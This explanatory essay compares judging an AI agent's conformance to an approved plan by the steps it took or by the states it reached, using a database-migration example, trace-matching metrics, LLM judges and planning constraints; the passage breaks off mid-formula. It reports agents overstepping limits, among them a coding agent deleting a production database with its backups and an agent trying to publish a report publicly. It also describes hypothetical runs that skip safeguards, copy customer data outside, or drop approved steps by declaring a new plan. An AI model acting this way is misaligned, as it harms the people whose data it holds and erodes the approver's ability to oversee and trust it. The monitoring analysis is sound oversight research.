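# Judging whether an AI followed its approved plan: by the steps taken or by the states reached

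## What it means to say that an AI carried out an approved plan

An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other services, and uses the results to choose its next action. Some agents write a plan and wait for approval before they change anything. The person who approved the plan may later want to know whether the agent carried it out, and there are two standards for judging this. Under the action-trace standard, an execution conforms if the agent took the prescribed steps in the prescribed order. Under the outcome-state standard, it conforms if the results specified in the plan came about, both at the end and at any earlier point for which the plan specified a result, whatever steps the agent took.

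When an agent takes every step and every step works, both standards lead to the same judgment. They can lead to different judgments when the agent uses a different tool from the one in the plan, skips a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, completes a step in name only, or does something nobody asked for. The dispute between the standards is largely about which one can be used to distinguish harmless departures from serious ones.

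### Proposing, evaluating and executing

One system proposes a plan, a person or another system evaluates it, and an executor carries it out within limits. Eric Drexler, at the University of Oxford, described this division of roles in 2023 as the "open agency model", an alternative to the older picture of advanced AI as a single agent whose plans are internal and possibly secret. In the open agency model, generative models draft competing plans in answer to a prompt, independent critics help choose among them, and task-bound agents carry out the chosen plan under schedules and budgets. The plans are documents that others can read, so they can later compare the execution with the plan. Drexler adds that open agency describes roles and relationships, and that the same highly capable model could in principle fill any or all of the roles.

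His follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), leaves the choice among plans to humans and has executors carry out the plan in increments, so that people can review and revise it along the way. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, describes execution as a set of bounded tasks with defined authority and resources. Those bounds matter for conformance because the list of steps may not include them, so an executor can take every step and still exceed its authority.

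Robotics had split planning from execution half a century earlier. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a robot system at the Stanford Research Institute in which one program, STRIPS, produced a sequence of actions and another, PLANEX1, carried it out. PLANEX1 executed only the part of the plan that the task required, and it is hard to count skipping unnecessary steps as a failure to carry out the plan.

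Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, offers a commercial version of the arrangement. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes its Plan Mode, in which the agent shows its whole plan up front and the user can edit it, approve it and still interrupt the work later. Anthropic introduced the mode because a long task can require dozens of actions, and users who must approve each one sometimes stop paying attention to the requests. Consistent with that, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to permit a single action. The same article describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request whose command had been replaced with a plainly dangerous one. Only 143 of them (13.6%) caught it.

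Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the requests with an automatic check, and a high rejection rate does not prove that people read plans well. Still, if users exercise most of their judgement when reviewing the plan, their approval protects them only as far as the AI follows it.

Often, though, an agent can't follow a plan exactly. Anthropic describes an agent that files travel receipts and finds that a hotel charge exceeds a nightly cap it didn't know about. It might ask to look up the expense policy, update the plan with what it learns and continue. An agent can fill some gaps like this by itself, but others depend on preferences that only the user can settle. An approver should therefore expect some difference between the plan and its execution.

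### A plan for a database, and the terms for judging it

Suppose that a company wants to change the structure, or schema, of its customer database, and that an agent proposes five steps:

1. Back up the database.
2. Test that the backup restores.
3. Migrate the data to the new schema.
4. Run the tests.
5. Drop the old table.

Under the plan, the migration must end with the new schema live, the tests passing, no rows missing and the old table gone. A complete, restorable backup must also exist from the start of the migration until the tests pass. An engineer reads the whole plan and approves it.

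The example is invented, but agents do act on live databases. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletion to the agent misreading a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage.

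The *approved plan* is everything that the engineer (or an evaluating system) accepted before execution: the steps, the required end state and the intermediate conditions. The *executor* is the agent that carries out the plan, and its *trace* is the ordered record of its actions, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A *state* is the set of recorded facts about the environment that hold at a given moment. Execution passes through a series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the state before the first action and the *end state* sₙ is the state when execution stops. An *intermediate condition* is a fact that the plan requires to hold at some point or over some stretch of the execution. If B(s) means that a complete, restorable backup exists in state s, then the database plan requires B(sᵢ) for every i from the start of the migration until the tests pass.

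In this notation, the action-trace standard tests the a's, which requires a rule for matching recorded actions to prescribed steps. The outcome-state standard tests the s's, which requires checks that can establish what the states were. A *combined standard* tests some actions and some states, and usually adds prohibitions.

A requirement about timing can apply to the steps taken or to the states reached. Since its third version, PDDL, a widely used language for describing planning problems, has let users require that a fact hold always, or at some time, in the states a plan passes through. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2023) applies the same temporal operators to the actions in the plan. For the database, one could require that the action "back up" come before the action "migrate", or that a usable backup exist before any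 data changes. An execution can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Both tests also depend on records, and records can be wrong. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) distinguishes the external world from a robot's internal model of it, and the robot's actions from its descriptions of them. The same distinctions apply to these records. A log line reading "restore test passed" describes an action, and an entry in a list of backups is part of a model of the world.

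A *departure* is any difference, harmless or not, between what the plan prescribed or promised and what happened. A standard produces a *false alarm* when it fails an execution whose only departures are harmless, and a *miss* when it passes an execution that contains a departure that matters. For these terms to make sense, which departures matter must be decided independently of the standard being tested. The natural criterion is whether an approver who knew the facts would have good reason to object to the departure.

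### Conformance, plan quality and task success

Whether an agent followed its plan is a separate question from whether the plan was good or whether the task succeeded. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, score the three separately. Plan Adherence measures whether the agent's actions follow its stated plan, Plan Quality measures whether the plan suits the goal, and Goal Fulfillment measures whether the user's goal was met. They point out that an agent can strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem.

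An executor can faithfully follow a bad plan. In the database example, it would be a mistake to plan to drop the old table before running the tests, but an executor that took those steps exactly as written would still have followed the plan. Following a plan does not guarantee success either. The company may have wanted the new schema because its queries were slow, and they may be just as slow after the executor has followed the plan completely.

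An AI's success at a task is weak evidence that it followed its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had language models write plans and passed each plan to a generic executor, which chose its actions one at a time in response to what it observed. A rule-based checker counted a plan's structure as preserved only if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Someone who looked only at final successes would not have seen these departures from the plan.

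Whether an agent followed its plan matters even when the result is right. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent. They note that a correct bug fix may come from sound reasoning or from a model's earlier exposure to the benchmark, and that the result alone does not show which. They also found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan at all, so a high conformance score is desirable only if the plan is good.

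Neither study tested individually approved plans. The models in the experiments by Oota and colleagues wrote plans that nobody reviewed, and Liu and colleagues gave their agents variants of a generic workflow for repairing software, which they describe as "only advisory". Much of the evidence on conformance has this limitation. Straying from the terms of an approval is more serious than straying from advice, and the studies don't measure how often agents stray from approved plans.

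### Four runs of the database plan

Suppose the executor carries out the database plan four times and reaches the promised end state each time: the new schema is live, the tests pass, no rows are missing and the old table is gone.

| Run | What the executor did | Complete, restorable backup from the start of migration until the tests pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took all five steps in order, but the backup was incomplete and the restore test used yesterday's copy | No |
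| 2 | Took all five steps, but made the backup with a different snapshot tool and ran the tests once more before migrating | Yes |
| 3 | Skipped the backup and the restore test, then migrated, ran the tests and dropped the old table | No |
| 4 | Took all five steps in order, and after migrating also copied the customer table to an outside service | Yes |

Anyone who looked only at how the runs ended would count all four as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that agents complete through violations, and the engineer would probably see something similar in every run except Run 2.

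The engineer wanted a backup so that the old data could be restored if the migration went wrong. A complete snapshot made with another tool and shown to restore serves that purpose equally well. The additional test run takes a little time and may help by showing whether any test was failing before the migration began. An approver might still object if, say, a contract required encrypted backups and only the named tool encrypted them. The choice of tool would then be part of what the approver cared about. We assume here that this engineer had no such reason.

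Run 1 looks more like the plan than run 2 does. Its log lists five steps in the right order, including a restore test that passed. But the test passed because yesterday's copy was sound, and it did not check the backup made that day. If the migration had corrupted the table, the company could not have recovered all of its data. The engineer objects to that risk, and the objection holds even though nothing went wrong. A backup can exist and still be of little use. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that, by the founder's account, PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as its live data, so one delete removed both.

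In run 3 the company faced the same kind of risk, for a more obvious reason. The engineer had agreed to a migration with a tested backup, but the executor migrated with no backup at all, which the engineer might well have refused. The engineer has reason to object to both runs, whatever the executor knew or intended. How much to blame the executor is a separate question. It would be natural to blame it more for run 3, since the faulty backup in run 1 could have been an honest mistake.

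Run 4 put no data at risk of loss. The backup was good, the steps were in order, and everything the plan promised happened. The engineer objects to an action that the plan never mentioned, which left an outside party with a copy of the customers' records. Deleting that copy later would not prove that nobody had read it. The plan didn't prohibit this action because people who write migration plans seldom list what a migration should leave alone.

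Anthropic reports a somewhat similar incident. After an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but Anthropic's automatic check blocked it. That agent was at least trying to finish a failed step. The copy in run 4 doesn't help complete any step of the plan, so the engineer cannot even read it as a clumsy attempt to carry out the plan.

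## The view that the prescribed steps must be taken in order

Under the action-trace standard, the engineer who approved the database plan is entitled to have its five steps carried out in order. Run 2 therefore fails, because it used a different snapshot tool and added a test run. That looks pedantic, and defenders of the standard have to explain why an approver should care about the steps taken when the result is right.

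### What the approver agreed to

An approver assesses one route and its side effects. Before approving the database plan, the engineer could consider how long the backup would take, where the tool would store the copy, who could read it there and how much the migration would slow the live service. The answers apply to the tools and the order in the plan. If the executor reaches the same end by another route, nobody has considered these questions for it. That route may be better, but the approval isn't evidence that it is. The executor has also made a choice that the engineer meant to keep by asking to see the plan first.

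The obvious reply is that taking the prescribed steps guarantees the intended result only if the plan predicts their effects correctly. Let f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) be the state the plan predicts after action aᵢ is taken in state sᵢ₋₁, and let g(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) be the state that actually results. If the starting state is the one assumed in the plan, and f and g agree at every step, taking the steps in order produces each predicted state. If f is wrong about even one step, the predicted states are no longer guaranteed from that step on.

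In run 1, f was wrong about the backup. The engineer had approved that step believing it would produce a complete copy, and had never agreed to migrate without one. An executor can therefore take every approved step and still reach a state the approver never assessed. Once f has failed, the argument from approval gives little support for continuing with the listed steps, but it does support going back to the approver.

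A stronger argument is that two executions can reach the same state and still leave the world different, because a state contains only recorded facts. No check on states can detect that difference. The company's records cover its tables, tests and backups, but probably not a temporary file that an unfamiliar backup tool leaves unencrypted on a shared disk. If the usual tool leaves no such file, requiring that tool prevents a harm that nobody thought to mention in the plan.

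Jia and colleagues give a related reason for examining actions, taken from earlier work on agent benchmarks: a result that looks correct can hide unsafe or invalid actions. Run 4 is an example.

But prescribed steps can also have unrecorded effects. At PocketOS, one deletion reportedly removed both the live data and the backups, so an executor could have backed up the database exactly as planned and still left it unprotected. The argument therefore depends on the side effects of the prescribed steps being better known than those of the alternatives. Engineers who have followed a procedure a hundred times have seen most of its side effects, and an executor that departs from the procedure loses the benefit of that knowledge. A plan newly drafted by a language model has no such history. Somebody read it before approving it, which is some help, but a reader can only weigh the side effects they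 foresee. This makes the argument much stronger for established procedures than for one-off plans.

Software makers' advice to developers is consistent with this. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, recommends comparing an agent's steps with an expected list when an update might have changed behaviour that developers had already settled, when the agent must follow a predefined workflow, or when a slight change in the order or details of the steps can lead to a very different outcome. LangChain, which makes open-source software for agents, gives the example of requiring an agent to look up a policy before it authorises an action. An agent that skipped the lookup might reach the correct end state by luck, but its next authorisation might violate the policy.

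Vendors recommend these checks but offer no measurements of how much harm they prevent. The recommendations do show that developers want some steps taken regardless of the end state.

### Early warning and the audit record

A check on steps can run while the executor works. In run 3 the executor started with the migration, but the plan called for a backup first. A monitor that compared each proposed action with the next step in the plan could have stopped the executor before any data changed. Someone who checked only the end state would have found the problem, if at all, after the old table was gone.

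That comparison is a little unfair to the outcome-state standard, which also covers intermediate conditions. A monitor could block the migration until there is a complete, restorable backup. This would stop run 3 just as early, and would also stop run 1, where a monitor of steps would detect nothing wrong. Early warning favours the action-trace standard mainly where nobody can reverse an action's effects or even observe them all. The copy in run 4 is such an action, and a monitor of steps can detect the request to send the table to an outside service before anything leaves the company.

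A record of the steps also helps people find out later what went wrong, because an end state rarely shows how it came about. If customers' rows turn out to be missing a month after the migration, a timed list of actions lets the company see what the executor did before the loss, and an investigator who also has the plan can start where the two differ. This is a good reason to keep a trace, but a weaker reason to fail every trace that differs from the plan, since a company can log an unplanned route as easily as a planned one. Any error in the plan's model also carries over into the record, so an auditor who trusted the log of run 1 would look for the fault somewhere other than the backup.

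A developer can build the order into the executor instead of checking it. One of Oota and colleagues' executors writes a complete plan and then works through it without replanning, and they accept its record of which steps it started as proof that it kept the order. But an executor can start a step without completing it. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, this executor completed every step of its plan in 54% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, before it used up its allowance of actions.

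### Rules for matching a trace to a list

To apply the action-trace standard, a checker needs a rule for comparing the trace with the plan. Developers already use several such rules to test agents. In their tools, a step is a *tool call*, which is the name of a program or service and the arguments the agent passes to it. The tester lists the expected calls in advance, and the software compares them with the calls the agent made. The list is the tester's idea of a good way to do the task, and nobody has approved it as a plan, but the same rules would work on an approved plan.

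*Evaluate Gen AI agents*, Google Cloud's documentation for a commercial testing service, defines the same three rules as ADK. Each rule gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Exact match* requires exactly the expected calls in the expected order. *In-order match* requires all the expected calls in the expected order but allows other calls as well. *Any-order match* requires all the expected calls in any order and also allows others. LangChain adds a *subset* mode, in which the agent may leave out expected calls but may not make any other calls.

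| Rule | Expected call missing | Extra call | Order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| In-order match | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Any-order match | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Subset | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Google Cloud also defines two scores between 0 and 1 that measure how much of the trace and the list overlap:

- Trajectory precision = calls in the trace that also appear in the expected list ÷ all calls in the trace.
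- Trajectory recall = expected calls that also appear in the trace ÷ all calls in the expected list.

Low precision means the agent took steps that weren't on the list, and low recall means it skipped steps that were. Neither score depends on order, so an agent that dropped the old table first and made the backup last would still score 1 on both.

All of these rules need a test for whether two calls are the same. By default, LangChain counts calls as equal only if both the tool and the arguments match. In a Google Cloud sample, the expected call and the agent's call switch off different household devices, but a rule that compared only tool names would count them as a match.

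In-order matching cannot give early warning, because it allows any number of extra calls and so no trace can fail until the executor stops. Suppose an executor migrates without a backup, runs the tests, drops the old table and only then works through the whole list from the top. The trace passes, because all five expected calls now appear in the right order and the three earlier calls count as extras. (The second migration would presumably fail, but the rule compares calls and not their results.) A monitor that uses exact matching, or enforces a direct prohibition such as "no migration before a backup", can warn the engineer at the first wrong call.

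LangChain points out that checking a trace against a fixed list of steps is fast and cheap and gives the same answer every time, whereas using a language model to read the trace costs more and may give varying answers. But Jia and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for web agents, as evidence that fixed rules are too rigid and often mark down valid traces that differ from the expected one.

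### A graded score for compliance

Scoring how closely the trace follows the plan is less brittle than giving it a pass or a fail. Liu and colleagues built such a metric for agents that repair software. Their standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. A program assigns each of the agent's actions to a phase. For example, opening a file counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as patching. The metric then compares the phases in the trace with those in the plan.

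Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m their number, and L the set of phases that appear anywhere in the trace. There are three component scores.

*Plan phase compliance* (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once:

PPC = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|

*Plan order compliance* (POC) measures order. For each planned phase, take the position in the trace where it first appears, and write these positions down in the order of the plan: i₁, i₂, …, iₘ. Then find the longest increasing subsequence (LIS), which is the longest selection of these numbers that rises from left to right, skipping numbers where necessary. Its length, divided by the number of planned phases, is the score:

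POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

*Plan phase fidelity* (PPF) falls when the trace contains kinds of action that the plan does not:

PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|

The overall score for *plan compliance* (PC) is the cube root of their product, which is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one of Liu and colleagues' example traces, the agent begins by reproducing the bug and turns to navigation only at the fifth action. Listed in plan order, the phases first appear at actions 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. In another example, the agent goes straight from navigation to patching and then submits its work. It skips two of the four phases, so PPC is 1/2. POC is also 1/2, because a missing phase has no position but m still includes it. The overall score therefore counts an omission twice. If neither trace contains any action outside the plan, the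 overall scores are 0.91 and 0.63.

Because POC uses first appearances, it detects a violation that in-order matching misses. The executor that migrated first and worked through the list afterwards would get a POC of 3/5. The metric also gives all phases equal weight, so leaving out a safeguard such as the restore test lowers the score as much as leaving out any other single step, regardless of what the step protects. The cube root then moves every score closer to 1.

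### Plan adherence as judged by a language model

Approved plans usually contain sentences such as "test that the backup restores", which can't be matched to a list of tool names without interpretation. Researchers have therefore asked language models to read the plan and the trace and score how well the trace matches the plan. The two rules below differ in how much freedom they leave the executor.

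Jia and colleagues' Plan Adherence judge is the stricter one. It checks whether the trace "strictly corresponds to each planned (or replanned) step" and gives a score from 0 to 3. Skipping a step breaks this correspondence, and reordering steps presumably does too, if their order is part of the plan.

Jia and colleagues tested the judge on traces from a research agent that wrote its own plans, which no person had approved. Human annotators had marked 281 errors in the test traces, 65 of which involved plan adherence, and the judge caught 89% of those 65. The annotators' marks confirmed 52% of the judge's flags, but Jia and colleagues think its true precision is higher because the annotators had missed some errors. They recommend the judge for debugging in which a person reviews every flag. On a three-point scale, the judge's overall scores agreed with a human's for 86% of the traces.

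Of the 65 adherence errors, 52 were in the most serious category, which somewhat supports the view that departures from a plan deserve attention. But the annotators marked only errors, so they did not count the harmless departures in the same traces.

The judge that Oota and colleagues used is more lenient. Its instructions are to break the declared plan into units that an executor can carry out and look for evidence in the trace that each one was completed. Extra actions and retries do not lower the score unless they replace a planned unit or prevent its completion. Neither a mention of a step in the agent's reasoning nor the success of the whole task is enough to show that a unit was completed. A trace that completes nearly all the important units gets 3, and one that omits a meaningful unit gets 2 or less. The instructions contain no criterion for order, which a separate rule-based checker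 tests.

Both judges accept changes of plan. Jia and colleagues compare the trace with each planned or replanned step. Oota and colleagues tell their judge to use the latest plan that the executor has explicitly adopted, and not to penalise a "valid revision" for differing from the steps it replaced. Accepting such changes is reasonable when the executor wrote the original plan and nobody reviewed it, but it could let an executor drop steps from an approved plan without the approver's consent. Before starting run 3, for example, the executor could have declared the backup unnecessary and adopted a three-step plan without it. It would then have followed that plan perfectly, and whether the judge objected would depend on how it interpreted "valid". An approver would need the rule to refer to the latest plan they had accepted.

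People also find these judgments difficult. Oota and colleagues had two annotators read 100 traces and decide whether each had preserved the structure of its plan. The two agreed on 71 of them. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35, and the rule-based checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. But when two members of Liu's team labelled 320 single actions by phase, they and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 on a comparable measure. Deciding whether a whole trace still follows a plan in plain language is much harder than labelling an edit as a patch, so the action-trace standard is less mechanical than it first appears.

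### Step-based verdicts on the four runs

The results below apply these rules to the database plan. Exact matching, in-order matching, precision and recall all use an expected list of the five tools that the plan names, and calls match if their tool names match. For the compliance scores, each of the five steps is a phase, the snapshot in run 2 counts as a backup, and the copy in run 4 counts as a sixth kind of action, outside the plan. Liu and colleagues designed their metric for software repair, so applying it to a database migration is only an illustration.

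| Run | Exact match | In-order match | Precision | Recall | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: incomplete backup, wrong copy tested | Pass | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2: other snapshot tool, additional test run | Fail | Fail | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 3: no backup or restore test | Fail | Fail | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
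| 4: customer table copied outside | Fail | Pass | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Exact matching passes only run 1, in which the company migrated without a usable backup. In-order matching also passes run 4, in which customers' data left the company. Both rules fail run 2, the only run the engineer has no reason to object to. They correctly fail run 3, where the executor visibly left out two steps.

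The graded score does no better at separating the harmless run from the others. Run 2 loses points because its first test run came before the migration. The plan's five steps first appear at positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 6, and the longest increasing subsequence has four numbers, so POC is 4/5 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.8, or 0.93. In run 4 all five steps appear in order, and the only penalty is for one kind of action outside the plan, so PPF is 5/6 and the overall score is 0.94. The run that sent data outside so scores slightly above the harmless one. The gap of 0.01 means little by itself, but no pass mark could accept run 2 and reject run 1 or run 4. PPF also counts kinds of action without regard to how serious they are. A check of free disk space with its own label outside the plan would have lowered run 4's score exactly as much as the copy did.

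The lenient judge would probably handle run 2 better, since a snapshot from another tool completes the step "back up the database" and an extra test run doesn't replace any step. By the same reasoning, it would give run 4 full marks. Run 3 would lose points for its omissions. Run 1's score would depend on how closely the judge read the trace, since a careful reader might notice that the restore test had opened yesterday's file.

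A defender of the action-trace standard can correct some of these verdicts by writing a more detailed plan. The engineer could list several acceptable backup tools, which would remove one objection to run 2. The plan could also require the restore test to open the file the backup step had just produced. That would catch the wrong file in run 1, but an incomplete backup may restore without error and still lack half the rows.

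Unplanned actions are harder to deal with. Exact matching forbids everything outside the list, so it rejects both the copy in run 4 and the additional test run. In-order matching allows both. To accept the test run and reject the copy, a checker needs information about what each action does to the customers' data. The tests leave it where it is and the copy sends it to someone else, but the order of the five approved steps doesn't show this.

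## The view that the promised states must be reached

Run 2 passes under the outcome-state standard but fails under both exact and in-order matching. A snapshot from another tool is still a backup, and an extra test run does not change any of the results promised in the plan.

### Steps as means

The engineer wanted a backup step in the plan because it would produce a backup. People likewise include most steps in most plans for their results, and would accept any other step that produced the same result without using more resources or adding risk. If so, a list of steps is an indirect way of asking for results, and the reader has to guess which features of each step matter.

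There are usually several good routes to a result. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tests plans written by language models by running each one in a formal model of the problem. It doesn't compare them with a reference plan, because more than one plan can be correct. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) likewise observe that agents can take very different paths through the same task. Nobody had approved a plan in either case, so these observations support judging task success by results. They support judging conformance to an approved plan the same way only if the approver also cared mainly about results.

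An executor that is not allowed to adapt will also fail when conditions change. If the plan names a backup tool and the disk it writes to is full, an executor bound to the steps has to stop, while one bound to the promised states can take a snapshot with another tool and carry on. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck in mud, backs out and plans a new route to the same destination. Stopping to ask is sometimes better, but every question takes some of the approver's attention.

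This freedom is useful only if the executor can find new steps that respect the approver's other conditions. Huang and colleagues found that adding a one-sentence constraint to a planning problem roughly halved the performance of the four language models they tested in 2025. Later models may well do better, but an approver has less reason to let an executor improvise if it often overlooks constraints.

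A check on states also catches a step that ran but did not work. The log of the vehicle in the mud contains a "move" action, but the vehicle has not moved. The backup step in run 1 has the same fault. A step can also do more than its description suggests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent with approval to mark an invoice as paid. The update succeeds, but it also sets off a database trigger, an automatic rule that adds a notification nobody approved. The agent made exactly the approved call, so only a check on the resulting data can reveal the problem.

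The standard objection is that a good result does not justify every way of reaching it. Run 1 risked the customers' records, even though it turned out well. Intermediate conditions answer this objection by restricting how the agent can reach the result. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning problems for language models, shows how restrictive such conditions can be. In one problem, an agent must cross a set of rooms to reach a red ball, and the shortest plan takes 4 actions. The constrained version requires that a green door stay locked throughout, that the agent visit a certain room, and that a purple box be in another room at that point or later. These conditions rule out the 4-action plan without prescribing the steps of another, and the shortest plan that meets them takes 14 actions.

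Some requirements on conduct are harder to express this way. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which violates the shop's policy but produces the correct final database. A defender of the standard could add "the customer has confirmed" to the recorded facts and require it to hold before the return. But if this strategy is extended until the state includes a full log of the agent's actions, any requirement on steps is also a requirement on states. The two standards therefore differ only if states describe the environment and leave out the agent's conduct.

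### Deriving intermediate conditions from the plan

An approver need not think of every intermediate condition, because some follow from the plan itself. A formal plan has an initial state s₀, a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ and a goal g, which is a set of facts. Each action has *preconditions*, pre(a), which must hold before the executor can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). Taking action a in state s produces the state

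(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in g. The definition includes the initial state because the same actions may have different effects, or be unacceptable, if they start from a different state. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the company might blocklist the vendor after approving the payment. Their system therefore ties each approval to the state in which the approver gave it.

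Six facts are enough for the database plan:

- O: the old table is in place with its data.
- B: a complete, restorable backup exists.
- V: a test has shown that the backup restores.
- N: the new schema is live with no rows missing.
- T: the tests pass.
- G: the old table is gone.

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | O | B | |
| 2. Test the restore | B | V | |
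| 3. Migrate | O | N | |
| 4. Run the tests | N | T | |
| 5. Drop the old table | O | G | O |

The initial state is {O} and the goal is {N, T, G}. To find what must hold after step k for the remaining steps to reach the goal, one starts from the goal and works backwards, a method that planning researchers call *goal regression*. Let regₖ be the set of facts needed after step k. At the end, regₙ = g. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the rule for each earlier point:

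regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ)

In words, remove whatever step i will supply and add whatever step i needs. For the database plan:

- reg₅ = {N, T, G}
- reg₄ = ({N, T, G} − {G}) ∪ {O} = {N, T, O}
- reg₃ = ({N, T, O} − {T}) ∪ {N} = {N, O}
- reg₂ = ({N, O} − {N}) ∪ {O} = {O}

After step 2, then, the executor needs only the old table, even though the first two steps existed to provide a backup. The calculation correctly gives the smallest set of facts from which the remaining steps will reach the goal, provided that each step works. A safeguard is needed only if a step fails, so goal regression can't identify it.

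The engineer can restore the backup requirement by making B a precondition of migrating, so that reg₂ becomes {O, B}. But reg₃ is still {N, O}, so the executor could delete the backup as soon as the migration finished, before anyone knew whether it had worked. Making B a precondition of running the tests as well would prevent that, although it is an odd precondition, since the tests can run without a backup.

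One can check everything the plan predicted, instead of only what the remaining plan needs. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe several rules between these extremes. Four of them require the following after step 3, given the preconditions in the table above.

| Rule | Facts checked after step 3 | Includes the backup? |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the last step and preconditions of the next | N | No |
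| The whole predicted state | O, B, V, N and every other recorded fact as predicted | Yes |
| All effects so far that no later step has undone | B, V, N | Yes |
| Needs of the remaining steps | N, O | No |

The first rule is the weakest. An agent can satisfy it at every step and still miss the goal, because the rule doesn't require rechecking earlier results, which something else may have undone. An agent that meets any of the other three through to the end has reached its goal. Checking the whole predicted state requires the most observation and produces the most false alarms. If a robot vehicle discovers unexpected mud, the check flags a difference even when the mud is nowhere near its route. On a live database, a customer changing their phone number during the migration would have the same effect. Only goal regression avoids flagging differences that don't interfere with the plan.

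Checking accumulated effects seems to suit this plan only partly. It requires the backup and ignores the phone number, as it should, but it would require the backup until the end, when the plan requires one only until the tests pass. No general rule can determine from the steps how long a safeguard should last, so the engineer has to specify it.

### Conditions that cover the whole run

PDDL3, the third version of the planning language introduced earlier, has operators for this purpose. Each sets a condition on the series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) defines them formally. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements about a state, and the examples apply the operators to the database plan.

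| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | Some table holds every customer's record |
| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | A test has shown that the backup restores |
| at-most-once φ | φ holds during no more than one unbroken stretch | The live service is read-only |
| sometime-before φ ψ | If φ holds in sᵢ, then ψ holds in some sⱼ with j < i | φ: the new schema is live; ψ: a backup exists |
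| sometime-after φ ψ | If φ holds in sᵢ, then ψ holds in some sⱼ with j ≥ i | φ: the service is read-only; ψ: the service accepts changes |

Sometime-before requires ψ to hold in a state strictly earlier than the one where φ holds, while sometime-after is satisfied even if ψ holds in the same state as φ.

The operators also differ in how soon a violation shows. Marzal and colleagues explain that a planner can discard a half-built plan as soon as it breaks an "always", "at-most-once" or "sometime-before" condition, but must wait for a complete plan before rejecting it under "sometime" or "sometime-after". The same holds for a monitor watching an execution. An approver who wants early warning should therefore use the first three where possible.

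"Sometime-before" is too weak for the backup condition because it only requires a backup to have existed in some earlier state. An executor could make a backup on Monday, delete it on Tuesday and migrate on Wednesday, and still satisfy it. The engineer wants the backup to last from the start of the migration until the tests pass. PDDL3 can require a fact to hold between two clock times, but nobody knows in advance how long the migration will take. PDDL3 also does not allow one operator inside another, which rules out combinations that might express "from this event until that one".

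An additional fact solves the problem. Let M(s) mean that the migration has started and the tests have not yet passed. In the approved sequence, M holds in s₂, the state in which the migration starts, and in s₃. The condition is then that M(sᵢ) implies B(sᵢ) for every i, or in PDDL3:

(always (imply (migration-open) (restorable-backup)))

Someone has to make sure the system records both facts. Huang and colleagues point out that the constraint syntax of PDDL3 cannot by itself express a condition that needs a new kind of fact. Recording the fact for M is simple bookkeeping, but for B it requires a test, such as restoring the new backup to a spare machine and comparing it with the old table row by row.

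### Comparing the final database with a reference

Researchers already grade AI agents at scale by checking states, mostly just the end state. In Yao and colleagues' benchmark, an agent works for a simulated shop or airline. It talks to a customer played by a language model, reads a policy document and uses tools that read or change a database. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

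For each task an annotator lists the calls that should change the database. Those calls determine a target database, and the software compares the target with the one the agent leaves behind. The score is

r = r_action × r_output,

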